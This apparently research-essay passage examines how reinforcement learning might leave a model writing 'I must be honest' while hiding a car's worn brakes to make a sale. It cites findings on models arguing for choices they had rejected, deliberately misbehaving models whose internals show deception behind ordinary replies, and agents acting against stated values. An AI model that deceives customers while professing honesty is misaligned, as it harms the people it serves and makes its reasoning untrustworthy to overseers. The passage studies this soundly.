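where $R_i$ is the reward for a text, $\bar R$ is the average reward, and $\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$ is the change that would make the text more likely. Suppose a model writes "I must be honest with the customer" in two texts, then reveals the worn brakes in one and hides them in the other. If hiding them makes the sale, the rewards are 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. The sentence about honesty gets a push of −0.5 from one text and +0.5 from the other, so it stays as common as before. Hiding the brakes becomes more likely. After enough training, the model would still write that it must be honest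 and then hide the brakes.

If a word's meaning is its role among other concepts, "honest" would then have lost part of its meaning in this model's reasoning, because it would no longer lead the model to tell the truth. No single training step would have rewarded this change in meaning.

Words in a model's reasoning should have a more stable meaning when later steps depend on them. If a model works out that a sum is 42 and then has to double it, it will probably get the wrong answer unless it treats "42" as 42. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the most active lens vectors harmed Sonnet 4.5's answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read back the results. A model can more easily ignore a remark about honesty, since it can write a fluent sales pitch without it. Reasoning about values may therefore be less reliable than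 reasoning about sums, even in the same model.

Models that browse the web for a user show signs of acting on what value words mean. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that putting a person's values into the instructions made agents' actions fit those values better. Some of the reasoning connected the value to the page, for example by looking for a family-owned business for someone who values tradition. But sometimes an agent mentioned universalism and then clicked on a discount instead of acting on that value.

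Gurnee and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what a model wrote and what the lens showed. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it had rejected. "BUT" was much more prominent in the lens than when the answer began with the option the model preferred. Yet the model argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. When they made its answer begin with a factual mistake or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. A well-argued case for a value is therefore weak evidence that the model would have chosen it. In models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, the lens also showed words for deception while the visible reply looked ordinary.

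These findings show that a model's actions can fail to match the value words in its reasoning, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is the cause. Rakshit and colleagues, for instance, studied reasoning that came from a prompt, and in the "BUT" experiment the researchers had begun the answer themselves. A direct test would compare copies of one model from before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could change "I must be honest about the brakes" to "I must be tactful about the brakes" in each copy's reasoning and count how often the warning disappears from the answer. If the change affects the earlier copy's answers but not the later copy's, "honest" has lost its ordinary role in the later copy's reasoning. The lens could then help show what replaced it, such as "sale" where the earlier copy had "truth".
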